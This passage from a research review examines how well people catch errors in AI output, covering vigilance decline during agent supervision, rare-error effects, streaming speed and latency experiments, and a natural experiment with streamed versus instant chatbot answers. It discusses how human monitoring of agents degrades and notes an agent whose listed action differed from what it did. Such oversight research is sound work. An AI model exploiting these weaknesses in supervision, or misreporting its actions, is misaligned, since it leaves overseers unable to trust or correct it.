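Chat answers are also too short for the vigilance decrement to matter. A 13-second stream ends long before attention declines, though someone who reads answers all afternoon may still tire. Agent runs are longer. GPT-6 Astra averages 19 minutes per task at its highest effort setting, which is long enough for most of the usual decline, and a person who supervises one run after another will spend much of the day past that point. Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, which fits this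 pattern, although clicking through prompts is a different task from watching in silence.

Watching several agents could make the decline start sooner, but the evidence conflicts. In one experiment described in the National Academies chapter, people who monitored three displays at once got worse from the first signal onward. In others, people monitored 6 to 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout.

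Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour rest or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay close attention had no effect. In another experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every 5 minutes markedly reduced it. The students in Metzner and colleagues' study spent about three hours in the laboratory and judged 540 passages, yet their accuracy didn't fall between the first half and the second. They had to answer after every passage and could rest after every 20, when they also learned how well they were doing. Reviewers of finished output can easily arrange their work this way, but an observer of a live agent can do so only if the agent waits.

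### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In an experiment from the 1960s that Klein and Feltmate describe, participants saw a row of six disks every 2 seconds and had to report when one disk was slightly larger than the rest. The share of rows with a larger disk varied between 2% and 36%. As that share rose, participants caught a greater proportion of the larger disks but also raised more false alarms.

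This suggests that people shift their criterion, which is sensible. If only 2% of rows contain a target, reporting a doubtful case would usually be a mistake. But the shift also makes people miss more of the rare targets.

The effect can be large even if people don't lose any ability. Reader A from the earlier example caught 70% of wrong passages and flagged 20% of correct ones, with a criterion of about 0.2. Suppose this reader switches to a model that makes fewer mistakes and gradually becomes more reluctant to flag passages, until the criterion reaches 1.0. With the same sensitivity, Reader A would catch 38% of wrong passages and flag 5% of correct ones. If the old model got 100 passages in 1,000 wrong and the new one gets 10 wrong, the number of missed errors falls from 30 to about 6. The final output is still much better, but the reader contributes less to its accuracy.

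Several experiments in the National Academies chapter found that people who had trained with frequent signals later did better than people who had trained with rare ones, whether the later signals were frequent or rare. An organization could try to use this by planting known errors in training material. When observers don't know where a signal will appear, they watch the places where signals are most likely and detect fewer overall. A programmer who expects mistakes in the complicated part of a change may similarly overlook one in the simple part.

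These effects don't clearly favor either way of checking, because the same errors are rare whether a person watches the output or reads it afterwards. Reviewers have more ways to compensate. For example, they can search the finished text for every figure and check each against its source instead of waiting for something to look wrong. The disk experiment used a simple visual signal, whereas judging whether a legal citation supports a claim takes knowledge as well as attention. A person without that knowledge would miss a bad citation even if bad citations were common.

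### Supervising a system that does the work

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less its operators practice the task and the less they know about its current state, so they are least prepared when the system fails and they have to step in.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this idea to AI agents. They argue that people lose situation awareness, meaning their perception and understanding of what matters in their surroundings, when they change from doing a task to receiving information about it. In the database merge, for instance, someone who had combined the two tables by hand would probably know which one had dates with the day first, while someone who had watched an agent do it might never have learned that the formats differed.

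Their argument goes further than Bainbridge's, because they hold that overseeing agents erodes the abilities that oversight needs. It has roughly these steps:

1. Agents make some errors that people can't reliably catch by looking at the output, so somebody has to supervise the run itself.
2. The supervisor has to follow plans, reasoning and tool calls that appear faster than anyone can properly review them, while also pursuing their own goal and answering requests for approval.
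3. People cope by taking shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, may trust that an agent will do what its plan describes, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests.
4. Since the agent does the work, supervisors get less practice in gathering evidence and judging it, and their skills fade.
5. With weaker skills they rely on the shortcuts even more, and oversight gets worse the longer it goes on.

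The second step is consistent with the reading speeds and the research on fast events. The third is also plausible, and explains how an expert supervisor can miss a silent defect. The argument depends most on the fourth step, which has less evidence behind it. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies that link long use of AI to weaker critical thinking and lost skills, as well as early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Their position paper reports no experiment of its own, and much of the evidence they cite is about people who hand work over to AI rather than people who supervise it carefully.

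If skills fade because the agent does the work, then someone who only reviews finished code loses at least as much practice as someone who watches it being written. Mitchell and colleagues' argument would then be a reason to do some of the work by hand, however one checks the rest. It would count against monitoring in particular only if passive watching tired people or made them complacent in a way that review does not. The vigilance experiments suggest that watching can do this, at least within a session, but they didn't follow people for months.

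Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in friction at important points and design interfaces that help supervisors regain awareness both during a run and after it. They also want employers to rotate supervisors, train them to recognize fatigue and give them ways to keep up their own skills. They don't conclude that people should stop monitoring.

### The case for following the work

There is also a good case for the opposite prediction, because someone who follows the work from the start may understand how its parts fit together and can object to a wrong direction before the system builds on it. Mitchell and colleagues accept that observing an agent in real time can help people spot mistakes early, but add that it often demands more than people can keep up with. Bainbridge's irony can even support monitoring, since an observer has at least had a chance to learn what the system was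 doing, while a reviewer who sees only the result has been out of the loop for the whole run.

In pair programming, one programmer types while the other watches and comments. The watcher can keep up because, as Zhou and colleagues note, people rarely type faster than 120 words a minute, about half the average reading speed. GPT-4o's stream is more than 20 times as fast as that typing speed. In interactive machine translation, the system suggests the next words and the translator accepts or corrects them before it continues, so the translator sets the pace. Any benefit from either practice may depend on a pace people can follow, and would not necessarily extend to a stream that is faster than they can read.

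Agents may be easier to follow than streamed text, because they spend much of their time waiting for tools. Suppose the 40-step database merge takes 10 minutes. The observer has an average of 15 seconds per step, enough to read about 60 words at normal speed. Four steps a minute is also slow compared with the 15 to 30 sounds a minute in Parasuraman's experiment. If the interface shows each step in a line or two, an attentive person can follow the actions and notice, say, that the agent has opened the wrong customer table. If each step includes 300 lines of new code, however, the observer can follow what the agent is working on but has no time to check whether the code is right.

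## Laboratory experiments on how the same answer is displayed

Laboratory experiments can keep an answer's words fixed and change only how they are displayed. No such study appears to have measured how many planted errors readers catch. Researchers have instead asked people how good an answer seems, what pace they prefer, or where in the answer a particular word was. These results are still relevant to checking, because a reader who likes an answer may look less hard for mistakes.

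### Speed and judged quality

Zhou and colleagues asked 297 people to imagine themselves as writers with an AI tool. Each person read the beginning of a text, clicked a button, and watched an AI-written continuation appear in red, one character at a time. Five of the ten texts were creative, such as part of a story for young adults, and five were professional, such as a business email from a tour company. GPT-4 wrote the texts in advance, so everyone read the same words, and the display style for each text was chosen at random.

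Zhou and colleagues tested five display styles. Three showed the text in its normal order, at 160, 600 or 6,000 words a minute. The other two ran at 600 words a minute but added the characters in reverse or random order. After each text, participants answered eight questions on a five-point scale, coded from −2 to 2. The table shows the average answers to four of the questions.

| Style | Words per minute | Comfortable to read | Quality of the text | Seems human | Trustworthy |
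|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 160 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Medium | 600 | 1.09 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Fast | 6,000 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Backwards | 600 | −0.10 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Random | 600 | −0.31 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.39 |

Because the words were the same, Zhou and colleagues had predicted that the style would not affect judged quality, but it had a small effect. The medium speed received the highest quality ratings, but only 0.14 above the fast speed on a scale that spans four points. The style accounted for about 19% of the variation in comfort ratings and about 2% in quality ratings.

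Some participants gave reasons unrelated to the text. One said the slow version gave "an illusion that the computer is using more power" and so made the answer seem accurate. Others thought the fast versions lacked depth or the random ones were more creative, although they had seen different texts in those styles.

The study found no reliable difference in trust between the three normal-order speeds. But the gap in trust between medium and fast was 0.13, almost the same as the gap in judged quality, even though it wasn't statistically significant, so the result doesn't show that speed affects judged quality but not trust. The backwards and random styles clearly lowered trust, and one participant thought at first that the tool was malfunctioning. A diffusion model that showed its half-refined text might make users suspect the same thing.

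Professional texts earned slightly more trust than creative ones, but there was no sign that the best speed depended on the kind of text.

A speed of 600 words a minute is about two and a half times the average reading speed of 238 that Brysbaert found, though Zhou and colleagues describe it as slightly faster than average reading. Participants who said they read along at that speed were therefore probably skimming or falling behind. GPT-4o's 2,700 words a minute is between the medium and fast speeds.

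The fast speed was close to showing finished output. The continuation of the business email, about 70 words long, took less than 1 second to appear at the fast speed, compared with 7 seconds at the medium speed and 26 at the slow speed. Display speed affected people's opinions of a text even though everyone could finish reading before answering the questions and still had the complete text in front of them. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found a much larger effect in the same direction among visitors to a French chatbot arena, who judged identical stored answers more harshly when the answers appeared almost at once.

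A display that makes every text look a little better will do the same for a text with a mistake in it, so a moderate stream is not necessarily better for readers. Jin and Gong (2026) compared streaming word by word with streaming line by line. According to Chen and colleagues, people accepted word-by-word answers more readily because they felt more immersed, but this advantage shrank when they needed to understand the content. If people also accept wrong answers more readily, they will enjoy the word-by-word display more but catch fewer errors. The shrinking advantage is somewhat reassuring, since anyone seriously checking an answer has to understand it.

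### The wait before the first word

Models that reason before they answer may leave the screen empty for many seconds. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, tested whether this wait changes how people judge and use the answer. They asked 240 adults in the United States to each complete three tasks with a chat assistant based on GPT-4o. Some people had creative tasks, such as inventing a slogan, and others had to give advice, for example to a friend thinking of becoming a full-time artist.

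Each participant waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for every answer to begin. The text then streamed at 25 tokens (about 19 words) a second in all three groups. The interface blocked new prompts and edits until an answer was complete, so participants could not send a correction when they noticed a mistake midway.

People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers 5.76 for thoughtfulness on a seven-point scale, while those who waited 9 or 20 seconds rated them 6.09 and 6.11. Ratings for usefulness were 6.19 after 2 seconds and 6.44 after 9, and the 20-second group's ratings did not differ reliably from either. The wait had no reliable effect on trust or on how clear and relevant the answers seemed.

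People sent about as many prompts after long waits as after short ones. About 90% copied text from the chat at least once and 46% pasted something, again with no reliable difference between the groups. If a long wait had made people much less careful, they might have copied more. But the logs don't show whether someone checked every sentence of an answer before copying it or copied it without reading it.

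NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better*, an article from the engineering school where Tan works, quotes Tan as saying that a short pause can make "the same response" feel more thoughtful. Participants saw different responses, because GPT-4o wrote them live to each person's prompts. Since participants were randomly assigned to wait times, the answers should have been similar on average. However, Tan and colleagues excluded 63 people whose typical wait was more than 20% over its target. This margin was 4 seconds in the 20-second group and only 0.4 seconds in the 2-second group, so the rule may have removed more people with slow connections from the group with the shortest wait.

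Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. Others suspected a technical fault. A few, mostly after longer waits, said they had adapted, such as by putting more into each prompt or double-checking the output. Five people, all in the 9-second group, used the time to plan their next question or reread the instructions. Rereading the instructions could help people check the output by reminding them what a correct answer has to contain, but very few did it unprompted.

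### Finding the pace people prefer

Xiao and Yang let readers adjust the speed of streamed text. They asked 100 native English speakers to read two passages by GPT-4o, a bedtime story for a six-year-old and an explanation of an economic concept. The text started streaming at a random speed between 3 and 8 words a second and paused from time to time. At each pause, the reader asked for it to go faster or slower.

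The speed first changed in steps of 2 words a second. Whenever a reader switched from "faster" to "slower" or back, the step halved, down to a minimum of 0.2. For example, if a reader starts at 5 words a second and asks for "faster" twice, the speed rises to 7 and then 9. If 9 feels too fast, the speed drops to 8, and if 8 then feels too slow, it rises to 8.5. After seven adjustments, the reader could accept the current speed or keep going.

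Preferred speeds varied a great deal from person to person. Their distribution was roughly log-normal, which means that the logarithms of the speeds follow a normal curve. Most people cluster at moderate speeds, and a few want the text much faster. With μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms, the stream speed that is fast enough for a share α of readers is

s(α) = exp(μ + z(α) σ),

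where z is the same function as in the formula for sensitivity. To be fast enough for 99% of readers, a stream needs 21.2 words a second for the bedtime story and 12.0 for the economics passage. GPT-4o's 45 words a second is more than twice the higher figure.

The measured difference between the two passages is probably too large, because Xiao and Yang excluded anyone who preferred a faster stream for economics than for the story, assuming they weren't paying attention. They also excluded people who always asked for more speed. These checks removed 21 of the 100 participants and guaranteed that nobody who remained contradicted the expected result. The direction of the difference is still plausible, since most people read harder text more slowly.

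The experiment also measured which speeds people preferred, not how well they read at those speeds. People were told to try to understand the text, but they weren't tested on it. The speed that would satisfy almost everyone for the story, 21.2 words a second, is nearly 1,300 words a minute, so the readers who chose the highest speeds must have been skimming. People looking for mistakes would presumably choose lower speeds.

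### Slowing the stream at difficult passages

To save computing power, Xiao and Yang propose streaming hard passages more slowly than easy ones. A server that generates text faster than people read it could use some of its computing power for other users instead. If half the users read stories at 21.2 words a second and half read economics at 12.0, the average is 16.6, which is 63% less than a uniform speed of 45.

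In a live service, the program has to judge how hard a passage is as the model writes it. Xiao and Yang tried two methods. One uses the Gunning fog index, an old readability formula. In the other, the language model itself adds a hidden score from 1 to 10 after each segment, where 1 stands for the most demanding text. The server then divides its capacity among the passages it is streaming. With n passages, scores s₁ to sₙ and a total capacity of k words a second, passage i gets the speed

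vᵢ = k × [α sᵢ / (s₁ + … + sₙ) + (1 − α) / n].

The setting α ranges from 0, where every passage gets the same speed, to 1, where speed is proportional to the score. Xiao and Yang used 0.5. With that setting, if a server splits 20 words a second between two people, one with a dense passage (score 3) and one with an easy passage (score 9), the first person gets 20 × (0.5 × 3/12 + 0.5 × 1/2) = 7.5 words a second and the second gets 12.5.

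They tested the scores on ten passages that GPT-4o had written to differ in difficulty, with 200 more readers who again adjusted the speed to their liking. The model's scores correlated with the typical preferred speed at 0.96 and the fog index at 0.83, though both figures rest on only ten passages. To be fast enough for 95% of readers, a uniform stream had to average 13.2 words a second, while one paced by the model's scores had to average 11.0, or 17% less.

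Xiao and Yang collected readers' preferred speeds and calculated how many of them would have received text at least that fast from an adaptive stream, but nobody in the study read one. They counted all those readers as satisfied, which assumes that text can't arrive too fast for comfort. Zhou and colleagues' comfort ratings suggest that it can, since people liked 6,000 words a minute less than 600.

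Adaptive pacing might help people monitor an answer, because they could keep up with more of it. But it slows down where the language is difficult, and mistakes also occur in easy sentences. "Take 500 mg twice a day" is short and simple, so the program would probably stream it quickly, even if the correct dose is 50 mg. A stream designed for checking would have to slow down at doubtful or important claims, which neither method detects. Xiao and Yang also leave out code, because they expect programmers to want it at full speed and look mainly at the result.

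Zhou and colleagues suggest letting users control how fast the text appears, as some video games do for their dialogue. Someone reading a finished answer already sets their own pace and can spend a minute on a number that looks wrong.

### Animated transitions against instant answers

Wu and Masson replaced the stream with animations that show how an answer relates to the prompt. They reviewed 800 pairs of prompts and answers and sorted the connections between them into seven types, each with its own animation. If someone asks for a story about Alice, the name moves from the prompt to where it appears in the story. If someone asks for a grammar correction, deleted letters fade out on a red background and new ones fade in on green. If someone asks for five sentences, a frame appears over the finished text to show whether it has five. Anything in the answer with no clear link to the prompt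 appears last.

Sixteen people aged 18 to 26 took part in three experiments that compared these animations with an answer that appeared all at once. Wu and Masson gave both versions the same total time. If an animation took 5 seconds, participants then saw the complete answer for 3 seconds before it vanished, while the instant version showed the complete answer for all 8 seconds. The animation could therefore do better only if watching it helped participants more than 5 extra seconds with the complete answer.

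Wu and Masson also tried the usual word-by-word display in a pilot but dropped it because it was clearly weaker than the instant version. Most of the tasks required the complete answer, so streaming left participants less time to review it. They give no figures, and it isn't clear how fast the pilot's stream was. The pilot is the closest these experiments come to comparing streamed and finished text on a checking task, and it favors finished text. But the result depends on the time limit. In ordinary use the answer stays on the screen, and a 5-second stream delays the reader by at most 5 seconds.

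The animations did better than the instant answers in all three experiments:

| Task | Advantage of the animation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Click where certain elements of the prompt appear in the answer | 47.5 pixels closer | 21 to 74 |
| Estimate how many words or objects the AI removed and added | 3.17 fewer errors in the count | 2.0 to 4.3 |
| Rate confidence that the AI followed an instruction | 0.62 points higher on a 5-point scale | 0.18 to 1.07 |

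In the first experiment, participants tracked two elements that could appear in up to eight places. On the monitor Wu and Masson used, 47.5 pixels is about 1.5 centimeters, or a few lines of text. Knowing where things are should help a reviewer go straight to the part that needs checking, though the experiment didn't test whether participants could tell if that part was correct.

The second experiment comes closer to error detection, because a person who asks for a grammar correction may well want to know whether the AI changed anything else. With text, participants' estimates were off by a total of 1.9 words with the animation and 7.8 without it. However, the animation marked every change in red or green and the instant answer marked none, so the advantage may come from the colors rather than the movement. A finished answer with the changes marked, like the diffs in code editors, might have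 done just as well, and the reader could have studied it for the full 8 seconds. Participants also only had to report the number of changes, so someone could get a perfect score without noticing that a change had made a correct date wrong.

In the third experiment, participants judged whether the AI had followed a highlighted instruction, such as to change only one particular sentence. Wu and Masson told them that the AI was imperfect, but every answer was correct. Participants' confidence in these correct answers rose by 20%, but Wu and Masson describe this as participants being 20% better at verifying the answers.

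This could reflect better judgment or just a greater readiness to say yes. If a persuasive display only raised the criterion of Reader A from the earlier example, from about 0.2 to 0.6, false alarms would fall from 20% to 10% and hits from 70% to 53%. In an experiment with only correct answers, the fall in false alarms would look like an improvement, and there would be no errors for readers to miss. Wu and Masson could have told the two explanations apart if half the answers had broken the instruction.

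The animations also have to be accurate. Wu and Masson tested whether a language model could choose them automatically, and 62% of the animations it produced for altered text fitted their definitions. Wu and Masson considered most of the others pointless but harmless. The score doesn't account for changes that the model failed to animate. A missed change would be the worst failure for someone checking an edit, because a passage with no red or green looks untouched.

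### From opinions to errors caught

When text appeared in its normal order, its speed and the wait before it had only small effects on people's opinions, with differences of under half a point in the studies by Zhou and colleagues and Tan and colleagues. Comfort ratings for text that appeared backwards or in random order were more than a point below those for the medium speed. Neither study tested comprehension. The most direct evidence on that is still the 1985 terminal experiment, which had small groups and uneven results.

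Confidence is harder to interpret. In the first two experiments by Wu and Masson, participants were both more confident and more accurate with the animations, so at least some of the extra confidence was justified. In the third, confidence rose by the same 0.62 points as in the first, but there was no accuracy measure to compare it with. This matters because a reviewer whose confidence rises without good reason will stop checking too early.

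A direct test of error detection would need both sound and flawed passages, and many readers. An experimenter needs about 350 independent judgments of flawed passages for each display to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 70% to 60% in the share that readers catch. If each reader judges ten flawed passages, that means at least 35 readers per display, and in practice more, because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other.

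The time allowed for reading could determine the result. Under an equal-time rule like Wu and Masson's, streaming uses up part of the reading time, which is fair for someone with a fixed amount of time. If readers can take as long as they like, as in Zhou and colleagues' study, the two displays become almost the same, because at GPT-4o's speed people do about 90% of their reading after the stream has ended, so any difference would probably be small. To isolate the effect of monitoring, an experimenter could slow the stream to reading speed or remove the text as soon as it was complete.

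Chen and colleagues suggest asking readers how likely a specific, checkable claim is to be correct before asking for their overall opinion of the answer. They would also tell half the readers that software sets the pace of the text regardless of how much work the model did. If a display changed people's opinions only because they took it as a sign of effort, this information should weaken the effect. The question about the claim would show whether the display affects what people believe about it, but not whether they would have noticed the error by themselves, because the question directs their attention to it.

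## A natural experiment with streamed and instant chatbot answers

Chen and colleagues analyzed votes from a public French website that, for about two months in 2026, streamed some answers and showed others almost at once. Unlike researchers in the laboratory studies, they did not choose the texts or set the tasks. Software chose between the two displays at random, to save money, which makes this a natural experiment, meaning that something other than the researchers assigned people to conditions. It concerns the first of the four comparisons, the same text streamed or shown at once.

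### How some answers came to appear at once

On the website, compar:IA, a visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor can vote for one or declare a tie. The site reveals the models' names afterwards. Visitors can also give each answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and add labels such as "complete", "superficial" or "incorrect". France's Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate run the site, and schools and universities use it widely. It had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by February 2026, according to *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026). The votes feed a public ranking of models, and developers can use some of the data for training.

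The site's designers thought that users might favor faster answers. Termignon and colleagues warn that faster answers may seem more fluent or reliable regardless of their content.

In March 2026, compar:IA began storing answers for reuse. When a visitor opened with a prompt that the same model had recently answered, the software randomly either requested a new answer from the model, which streamed as usual, or reused a stored one.

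The programmers wanted the stored answers to look streamed. The software split each one into about fifteen pieces and was supposed to pause for 0.2 seconds after each piece. But whenever the model on the other side of the screen produced text, the server cut the pause short and sent the next piece. Stored answers therefore appeared in full in a median of 0.3 seconds, and three quarters took no more than 1.1 seconds. Streamed answers to the same set of prompts took a median of 4.3 seconds, and a quarter took more than 20.

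### Checking that the draw was random

The public data show which answers came from the store, but not which ones could have. Chen and colleagues used the logs and the site's source code to identify 11,699 answers that could have been either streamed or instant. Of these, 65% were instant.

Even within the same week, instant answers came from smaller models on average than streamed ones, and went more often to visitors who had picked the models themselves. These differences disappear when comparing answers by the same model to the same prompt. In those comparisons, whether an answer was streamed or instant had no reliable link to the time of day, the visitor's experience with the site or the side of the screen, though instant answers were about 1% longer. Of all the instant answers in the period, 93% matched an earlier streamed answer word for word, and the rest probably came from conversations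 missing from the public data.

To estimate the effect on votes, Chen and colleagues used a regression of the form

W = β (R_left − R_right) + adjustments.

W is 1 if the left answer won and 0 if the right one did. Each R is 1 if its answer was instant and 0 if it streamed. β is the change in an answer's chance of winning when it is instant rather than streamed. The adjustments account for the prompt, the pair of models, the week and which of the two answers could have come from the store.

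### The votes

Instant answers lost by a wide margin.

| Comparison | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An instant answer against a streamed one | 474 | The instant answer won 22% |
| Answers to the same prompt, with the adjustments above | 1,005 | Appearing at once lowered the chance of winning by 25.8 points (95% interval 17 to 34) |
| The same stored text, shown both ways to different visitors | 644 | The text won 57% when streamed and 29% when instant |

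*All figures leave out ties.*

The last row covers 265 texts and shows that differences in wording don't explain the result. Its comparison is less strictly random than the second row's, because most of these texts appeared at least once outside the draw. The instant copy also always came after a streamed one, typically by less than an hour, so if a class was using the site together, some students may already have seen the answer on a neighbor's screen. But the 44 texts that were in the draw every time gave a similar penalty of 28.2 points, so the order probably isn't the main reason for the penalty.

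In the site's other votes, an answer twice as long as its rival won about 10 points more often, a smaller difference than the one between streamed and instant answers. When one answer was instant and the other streamed, the share of voters who declared a tie also fell by about 10 points, from 36%. Some voters who would otherwise have seen no difference apparently saw one, and they mostly preferred the streamed answer.

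Most visitors didn't pick a winner, however. Across all 11,699 answers, showing an answer all at once instead of streaming it lowered its chance of winning a vote by 1.5 percentage points, from 11.2%, and raised its chance of losing one by 2.3 points, from 11.0%.

The penalty is still much larger than would be expected from the laboratory ratings of display speed. This may be partly because a vote against the instant answer counts the same whether the voter finds it slightly worse or terrible. Visitors to the arena also saw two answers side by side, whereas participants in the laboratory rated one text at a time.

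### Accusations of error, without a record of the errors

The labels that visitors attached to their votes are the closest measure of error detection. Compared with the streamed answer beside it, an instant answer was 21.0 percentage points less likely to be labeled "complete", 12.7 points more likely to be labeled "superficial" and 8.0 points more likely to be labeled "incorrect" (95% interval 2 to 14). For identical text, the increase in "incorrect" was 7.0 points (3 to 11), which is large for a label that visitors gave only about 6% of the time.

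The text was identical in both displays, so the extra accusations must come from the way people judged it. But nobody recorded which answers were wrong, so it is unclear whether the instant display made visitors too harsh or streaming made them too lenient.

Suppose people judge 1,000 answers, 100 of which contain an error. They flag 60 when the text streams and 130 when it appears all at once, an increase of 7 percentage points. The table shows one way to reach 60 and three ways to reach 130.

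| Display and reader | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streamed | 32 | 28 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Instant, readers object more readily | 52 | 78 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Instant, readers discriminate better | 80 | 50 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Instant, readers discriminate worse | 32 | 98 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

*The numbers are invented.*

In the second row, the criterion changes but sensitivity does not, so readers catch 20 more errors and raise 50 more false alarms. In the third row, the instant display makes people better checkers, and in the last row it only adds false alarms. The votes on compar:IA are compatible with all three outcomes.

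The "incorrect" label may also have little to do with errors. Visitors chose labels along with their vote, so someone who already disliked an answer could have ticked "incorrect" to justify the vote. The larger shifts in "complete" and "superficial" suggest a general dislike of the instant answers, since someone who had found a specific mistake would have had less reason to also call the answer superficial.

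Researchers could grade the stored texts for accuracy, since compar:IA publishes its conversations. But Chen and colleagues had only 1,336 votes on texts that appeared in both streamed and instant form. If about 6% of those votes carry the label, researchers would have about 80 labeled votes to analyze, probably too few to separate a change in sensitivity from a change in criterion.

### The answer on the other side of the screen

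When one answer appeared instantly, the model on the other side of the screen was usually still writing, and visitors may have preferred the answer they could watch being written. Votes can't be used to test this, because they always compare two answers. Thumbs-ups might help, because each applies to just one answer and in some conversations both answers were instant.

When both answers streamed, 5.6% of answers got a thumbs-up. That rate was 3.0 points lower for an instant answer beside a streamed one, and 1.4 points lower (95% interval 0.4 to 2.4) for an instant answer beside another instant one. The thumbs-down rate rose from 1.5% by 2.1 and 0.9 points in the same two cases. The contrast with a streamed answer therefore seems to account for roughly half the effect. The rest remained when both answers were instant, though that estimate is less certain.

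Visitors also had more time to look at an instant answer while the other answer was still being written, and may have found more wrong with it. If so, a streamed answer that finished early should be rated lower too. But in conversations with two streamed answers, when one was slow, the other got slightly more thumbs-up. The answer that took longer for its length didn't get more votes either, so people were not simply favoring whichever finished last.

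### Short and repeated prompts

Only prompts that several people had entered in the same words could trigger a stored answer. Ten prompts account for 62% of the 11,699 answers, and one alone for 19%. Many were short questions, such as what the capital of France is. Answers to such questions stream so quickly that the two displays hardly differ.

The votes depend less on such questions. Without the prompt that received the most votes, which accounts for 6% of them, the penalty is still 24.3 points. Without prompts about the date or current events, where a stored answer might be out of date, it is 24.7. More than half the votes were about pairs of answers that averaged over 1,500 characters, or roughly 250 words. The penalty there was 48.1 points, compared with 19.1 for answers under 300 characters. Longer answers give the display more time to make a difference, but the estimate for short answers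 is very imprecise, and Chen and colleagues found no reliable trend in another test, based on each answer's expected length.

How carefully people read is harder to establish. Teachers probably assigned some of the prompts, and a student comparing chatbots in class may not care whether either answer is right. Termignon and colleagues acknowledge that some visitors may vote without reading both answers carefully and may judge by length, tone or formatting. If the penalty comes mainly from those visitors, it is weak evidence about a person checking a medical summary line by line.

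### Visible effort or easier reading

Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for the penalty. One is the labor illusion, in which people value a service more when they can see work being done for them. Buell and Norton tested this in *The Labor Illusion* (2011) with simulated travel websites. Some participants waited while a changing list showed which airlines' sites the program was searching. Others saw only a progress bar while they waited, and some got the results immediately. All participants got the same flight results.

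In one experiment, 118 people tried both an instant website and one that made them wait, then chose between them. When the slower website showed its search in progress, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a 60-second wait. When it showed only a progress bar, the figures were 42% and 23%. In another experiment, people valued a website that showed its search more than one that didn't, but whether the website searched 3 sites or 36 made no reliable difference.

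A streamed answer may benefit in the same way, because the user appears to be watching the model write it. A stored answer took just as much work to generate, but the model did that work earlier, for another user.

The other explanation is that text is easier to follow when it appears gradually. Readers may skim a block that appears all at once, or mistake it for a stock reply. Both explanations predict that the instant answer will lose, so we can't use the votes to tell them apart.

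The difference matters for checking because streaming might help people find errors if it makes an answer easier to read, but may lead them to let more errors pass if it merely earns goodwill. Buell and Norton found a limit to that goodwill, though. On a simulated dating website, people who watched the search for 15 seconds and then got an unattractive match rated the service 2.47 out of 7, compared with 3.24 for people who got such a match instantly. If chatbots work the same way, visible effort would lower people's opinion of an obviously bad answer and raise their opinion of one that looks fine, including one with a silent defect.

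The experiment Chen and colleagues propose could separate the two explanations. All readers would get the same answer over the same length of time, but for some it would appear at a readable pace, and for others most of it would arrive in a burst at the end. Half the readers would learn that software sets the pace. If text that appears at a readable pace keeps its advantage even among those readers, easier reading is the better explanation.

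The final burst would leave readers looking at a nearly empty screen most of the time, and Buell and Norton's participants disliked waiting with nothing to watch. Adding a third group that received the whole answer immediately would show how much of the difference comes from that wait.

### When a stream is slow

Chen and colleagues also looked at 324,029 conversations in which both answers streamed. To separate the effect of slowness from the effects of difficult questions and long answers, they used days when a model was unusually slow for other visitors too. Taking twice as long had no detectable effect on an answer's chance of winning, with an estimated range of −5.4 to +1.4 points. In the laboratory, Tan and colleagues found that answers seemed more thoughtful after a longer wait, but their study delayed only the first word, while the delays in Chen and colleagues' data also slowed the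 writing.

Doubling the time answers took reduced the share of visitors who asked a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from 23%. Most of the drop came in the slowest fifth of conversations.

WildChat, a collection of conversations from a site that offered free access to ChatGPT, shows a similar pattern in ordinary use, where people talked to one chatbot and did not vote on replies. Across 4.4 million replies, users were less likely to send another message after a slow reply. The effect was clear for the older GPT-3.5 models, but the estimate based on congestion showed no reliable effect for the newer models.

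Chat users challenge claims and ask for corrections in follow-up messages, so slow answers could leave more errors uncorrected. But users also stop when they have what they need, and neither dataset shows why they left.

Arenas can keep these effects out of their rankings by displaying both answers in the same way. Copilot Arena, a similar service for programmers, shows its two code suggestions only when both are complete (Chi, Chen and colleagues, *Copilot Arena*, 2025). Programmers therefore have to wait for the slower model, and the longer they waited, the more often they accepted neither suggestion.

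## Experiments on checking midway or only at the end

An agent that pauses for checks spares the user from watching it in between, but users might as well do the task themselves if it pauses after every step. If they check only at the end, one early mistake can spoil the whole run. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out which schedule of checkpoints takes the least time and tested it in an experiment.

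### How people deal with a failed run

The team first observed eight people using three commercial agents for five tasks, such as booking a hotel, turning invoices into a spreadsheet and playing the cooking game Overcooked. In four of the five tasks, participants checked only at the end. They usually went through the same stages:

1. Confirm: they compared the final screenshot with what they had asked for.
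2. Diagnose: if something looked wrong, they went through the recorded steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one.
3. Correct: they told the agent what to do differently.
4. Redo: they waited while the agent repeated the work from that step onward.

The most common error was a mismatch between what the agent listed and what it did. In one case, the agent listed a click on July 4 but the screenshot showed July 9, so someone who read only the list would have missed the mistake. Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end.

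### The expected time of a schedule

Zhou, Roy and colleagues turned these stages into a formula. Suppose a task has N steps and the user has verified everything up to step i. If the next check comes after step j, the expected time until the task is correctly finished is

T(i, j) = cⱼ + P · V(j) + Σ Fₘ · [(dᵢ₊₁ + … + dₘ) + xₘ + (rₘ + … + rⱼ) + V(m − 1)],

where the sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j, and

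- cⱼ is the time the user needs to confirm the state of the task after step j;
- P is the probability that the agent gets all the steps from i + 1 to j right, which is the product of their accuracies;
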